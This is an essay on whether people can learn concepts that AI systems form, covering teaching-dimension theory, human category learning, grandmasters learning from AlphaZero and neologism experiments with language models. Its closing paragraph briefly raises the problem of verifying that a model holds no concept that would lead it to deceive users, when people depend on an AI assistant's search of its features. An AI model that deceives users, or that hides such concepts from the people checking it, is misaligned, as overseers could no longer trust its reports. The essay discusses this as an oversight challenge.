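A learner usually needs far more examples to discover a distinction than a teacher needs to convey it. Suppose the station sparrows always take crumbs below a certain temperature and never above it. An observer knows that a cut-off exists but not where it is. If she visits on random days, and every temperature in the range is equally likely, after n visits the nearest temperatures she has tried on either side of the cut-off are each about 1/n of the range away from it. She therefore needs on the order of 1,000 visits to locate the cut-off to within 1/1,000 of the range.

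If she could set the temperature herself, she could test the middle of the range, then the middle of the half that remained, and so on. Ten tests would be enough, because halving the range ten times divides it by 1,024. A teacher who already knew the cut-off could show it to her with only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, uses the same kind of problem to show why teaching needs its own theory. The learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n random examples and to 1/2ⁿ with n examples the learner chooses, while two examples chosen by a teacher are enough for any precision. Reaching a precision of one part in a million therefore takes about a million random examples, about 20 chosen by the learner, or two chosen by a teacher.

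Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, which later appeared as a journal article in 1995, call the number a teacher needs the teaching dimension. Informally, it is the smallest number of examples that will always let a helpful teacher single out the right concept from a given class. For rules that require several features at once, *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives their result as:

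teaching dimension = min(r + 2, n + 1)

Here r is the number of features that matter and n is the total number of features. If 17 features out of 1,000 matter, the teacher needs 19 examples. Two birds that qualify and have only those 17 features in common show that the other 983 don't matter. Another 17 birds, each lacking only one required feature, a different one each time, show that all 17 are necessary. If each feature were present in half of all birds, independently of the others, an observer watching birds at random would see about 131,000 on average before meeting one that qualified.

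These savings require the learner to know what kind of rule to expect, to perceive the examples accurately, and to see consistent examples. If sparrows sometimes refused crumbs on cold days, two birds would prove very little. The teacher could still state the cut-off, but the observer would have to take it on trust or check it against many birds.

Some rules take a huge number of examples to teach, even when every example is reliable. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that fairly short rules built only from "and" and "or" can require exponentially many examples. Suppose a bird qualifies if it has at least one feature from each of 20 pairs. There are about a million ways to qualify with exactly one feature from each pair. For each of them, another short rule gives the same answers everywhere except in that one case, so the teacher would have to show them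 all. Servedio also found a natural class of concepts for which the teacher's own calculation is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast enough for large cases.

But a person can state the rule about the 20 pairs in one sentence, followed by a list. Human teachers can describe a rule as well as show examples, which makes many distinctions much easier to teach than the teaching dimension suggests. The teacher must first know the distinction, though, so when it exists only inside a model, researchers have to find it before they can teach it.

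### How people come to use narrower categories

People already learn finer categories than the ones they normally use. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) found that people divide common objects most readily at a middle level, which they called the basic level. "Chair" is basic, "furniture" is broader and "kitchen chair" is narrower. On their account, basic categories carry the most information, differ most clearly from one another and have the highest cue validity, meaning that an object's features predict its category best at this level.

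Rosch and colleagues attributed this level largely to the structure of the world, but a shortage of examples could also keep people there.

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested whether experience changes the basic level. Three experiments compared people's performance as experts in one domain and as novices in another. In their domain of expertise, people used narrower categories as readily as basic ones, and the narrower categories were just as distinct from one another. A birdwatcher who sees a small brown bird may think "chipping sparrow" as quickly as someone else thinks "bird". Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, describe this as a downward shift in recognition and discuss it in experts on birds, cars and dogs.

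We would expect this shift if more data made people's concepts finer. Comparing the same people in two domains makes it unlikely that the experts just had better eyesight or memory. But birdwatchers also learn from field guides and more experienced friends, so these studies don't show how much they learned from sightings alone. The studies also used only categories that people had already established. The results show that people can learn finer categories than an ordinary person has, but they don't show where the limit is.

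### Rules with many conditions

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Jacob Feldman (2000) studied why some concepts are harder to learn than others. His participants saw pictures of imaginary amoebas that differed in features such as the size and shape of their nuclei, and learned to tell one species from the rest. The rule for each species combined up to four yes-or-no features.

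Feldman measured a rule's complexity by the number of feature terms in the shortest formula for it, using "and", "or" and "not". "Large and round" has two terms, so its complexity is 2. "Large and round, or small and square" has a complexity of 4, because its shortest formula needs two terms for size and two for shape. This measure predicted well how difficult people found each rule to learn.

Two rules that depend on the same features can therefore differ a lot in difficulty. A rule that requires 17 features has a complexity of 17, and a person could check them one by one against a list. But if each of the 131,072 combinations of those features had its own outcome, with no pattern, even the shortest description would be almost as long as a table of them all. A person could look up an entry in that table but couldn't keep it all in mind.

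The measure also depends on which words a learner already has. Suppose an amoeba belongs to a species if it has an odd number of three particular features. The shortest formula mentions features ten times, but someone who can count can state the rule in a few words. A new concept may similarly make a complicated rule short enough to learn.

Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, considered Feldman's result important but asked how far it would extend beyond such a restricted set of concepts. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, extended it to categories covering simple or irregular regions of a two-dimensional space, and again found that the length of a category's description affected how well people learned it. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* interprets such results as evidence that people look for the simplest category that fits the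 examples. If so, people may tend to miss an irregular distinction even when they have seen enough examples to justify it.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The chess study that Hewitt and colleagues cite is the most direct test of whether people can learn concepts a machine developed on its own. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal activity.

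Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lacked. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the team compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones it had considered. They looked for patterns in the network's activations that were consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, along the preferred continuation. Such a pattern might represent something the continuation was meant to increase or avoid, such as control of space. The method favoured patterns that involved few activations,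 and the team treated each pattern it found as a candidate concept.

The team kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play, which shows that teaching a concept can take much less training than discovering it.

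This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Some candidates applied to only one position or represented ideas players already knew, so the figure doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. The team then removed 27.1% of the rest because activity from human games could account for them about as well as activity from AlphaZero's games. About 1.7% of the candidates passed both stages.

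Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues never told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

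| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

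The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, an ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts would be at least 0.3. An average of 0.85 would still be unlikely to occur by chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions or took the second test without any teaching, so the players may simply have learned to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it because they look for unusual ideas anyway. In a separate comparison, AI students taught with a concept's positions learned more than AI students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. But the students taught a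 concept also improved on random positions, which gives some reason for doubt about what the grandmasters learned.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster chose to move a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice its queen a few moves later. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece are both familiar ideas in chess, but players rarely combine them like this. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, then studied the solutions and solved two of the next four.

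The concept is therefore unfamiliar mostly in how it combines known ideas and when it applies. Even the research team could not say exactly what the puzzles had in common, so if the players did learn the concept, they learned to use something that nobody could fully put into words.

The study has little bearing on data budgets for language, because AlphaZero learned from its own games and not from text. It also involved some of the world's best players, whom Schut and colleagues chose because they expected only experts to have knowledge close enough to AlphaZero's to learn from it. They suggest that other players might need a different kind of teaching.

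### New words for machine concepts

Chess players could learn from examples because chess has clear puzzles with best moves. For other subjects, Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for machine concepts so that people can discuss them. A short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse", though they accept that a long enough description in existing words could probably convey any concept. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a model's concept is the same as the most similar human one. They also say that naming a concept doesn't explain it, and that a useful new word should refer to something just beyond what people already understand.

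Their method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. In one test, they had Google's Gemma write several answers to each of a set of questions and score them. They then used the best and worst answers to train a new word to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for ones that were "extremely" good in this sense, compared with 3.2 when asked for ones that were "extremely not" good.

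A person could learn something about Gemma's standards by reading those answers. One good answer was an effusive tiramisu recipe, and the request for a bad recipe produced a refusal. But effusiveness and refusal are familiar ideas, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone learned the new word.

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), asked models to explain their new words. The researchers trained one word to produce incorrect answers, and when they asked the model about it, the replies made clear that the word meant wrong answers. They already knew this because they had chosen the training examples. They would have more trouble checking an explanation of a concept they didn't already have.

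*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a model that learned a new word for single-sentence answers and gave "lack" as a synonym. When researchers asked for "a lack answer", the model's responses became much shorter. People don't normally associate "lack" with short answers, but the concept itself is ordinary. A researcher who knew only that "lack" was a synonym might have mistaken it for evidence of an alien concept.

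These experiments mostly show that models can learn new words. To test whether the proposal helps people with unfamiliar concepts, researchers would need to give people a new word, let them study how the model uses it, and see whether they can apply it to new cases. A control group could study the same cases without the word.

### Learning one concept and surveying millions

People could not learn all of a model's concepts, even if they could learn any one of them. The longest feature list for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million entries, about 850 times the number of words and idioms that Mollica and Piantadosi estimate an adult knows. At a minute per feature, one person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 280 years to read the list. Feature splitting may inflate the number of entries, but reading only one in a hundred would still take almost three years.

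Hewitt and colleagues make a similar argument against trying to explain models by mapping all their parts. They doubt that this approach can keep up as models grow, and note that researchers have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system without gaining a meaningful understanding of it.

People don't need to survey all of a model's concepts. A beekeeper can ignore those about maritime law, and a researcher who wants to understand why a model gave a particular answer needs only the features involved in it. A sparse autoencoder that keeps 64 features per token would list at most 64,000 for a thousand-token answer. Many would be repeats, and most would probably have little effect on what the researcher wants to explain.

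Looking things up works best when most of the explanation is already familiar. A dictionary helps a reader who knows nearly all the words in the definition. If the explanation of one machine concept depended on twenty equally unfamiliar ones, the reader would have to learn those first, and perhaps also the concepts needed to explain them.

The person also has to know what to look up. A researcher investigating one strange answer can start from that answer. But someone who wants to be sure that a model has no concept that would lead it to deceive users can't check only a few entries, because the important one may be one nobody has thought to look at. An AI assistant could search the whole list and pass on the most likely candidates, each of which a person might learn in an afternoon, but the person would still be relying on the assistant not to have missed any.
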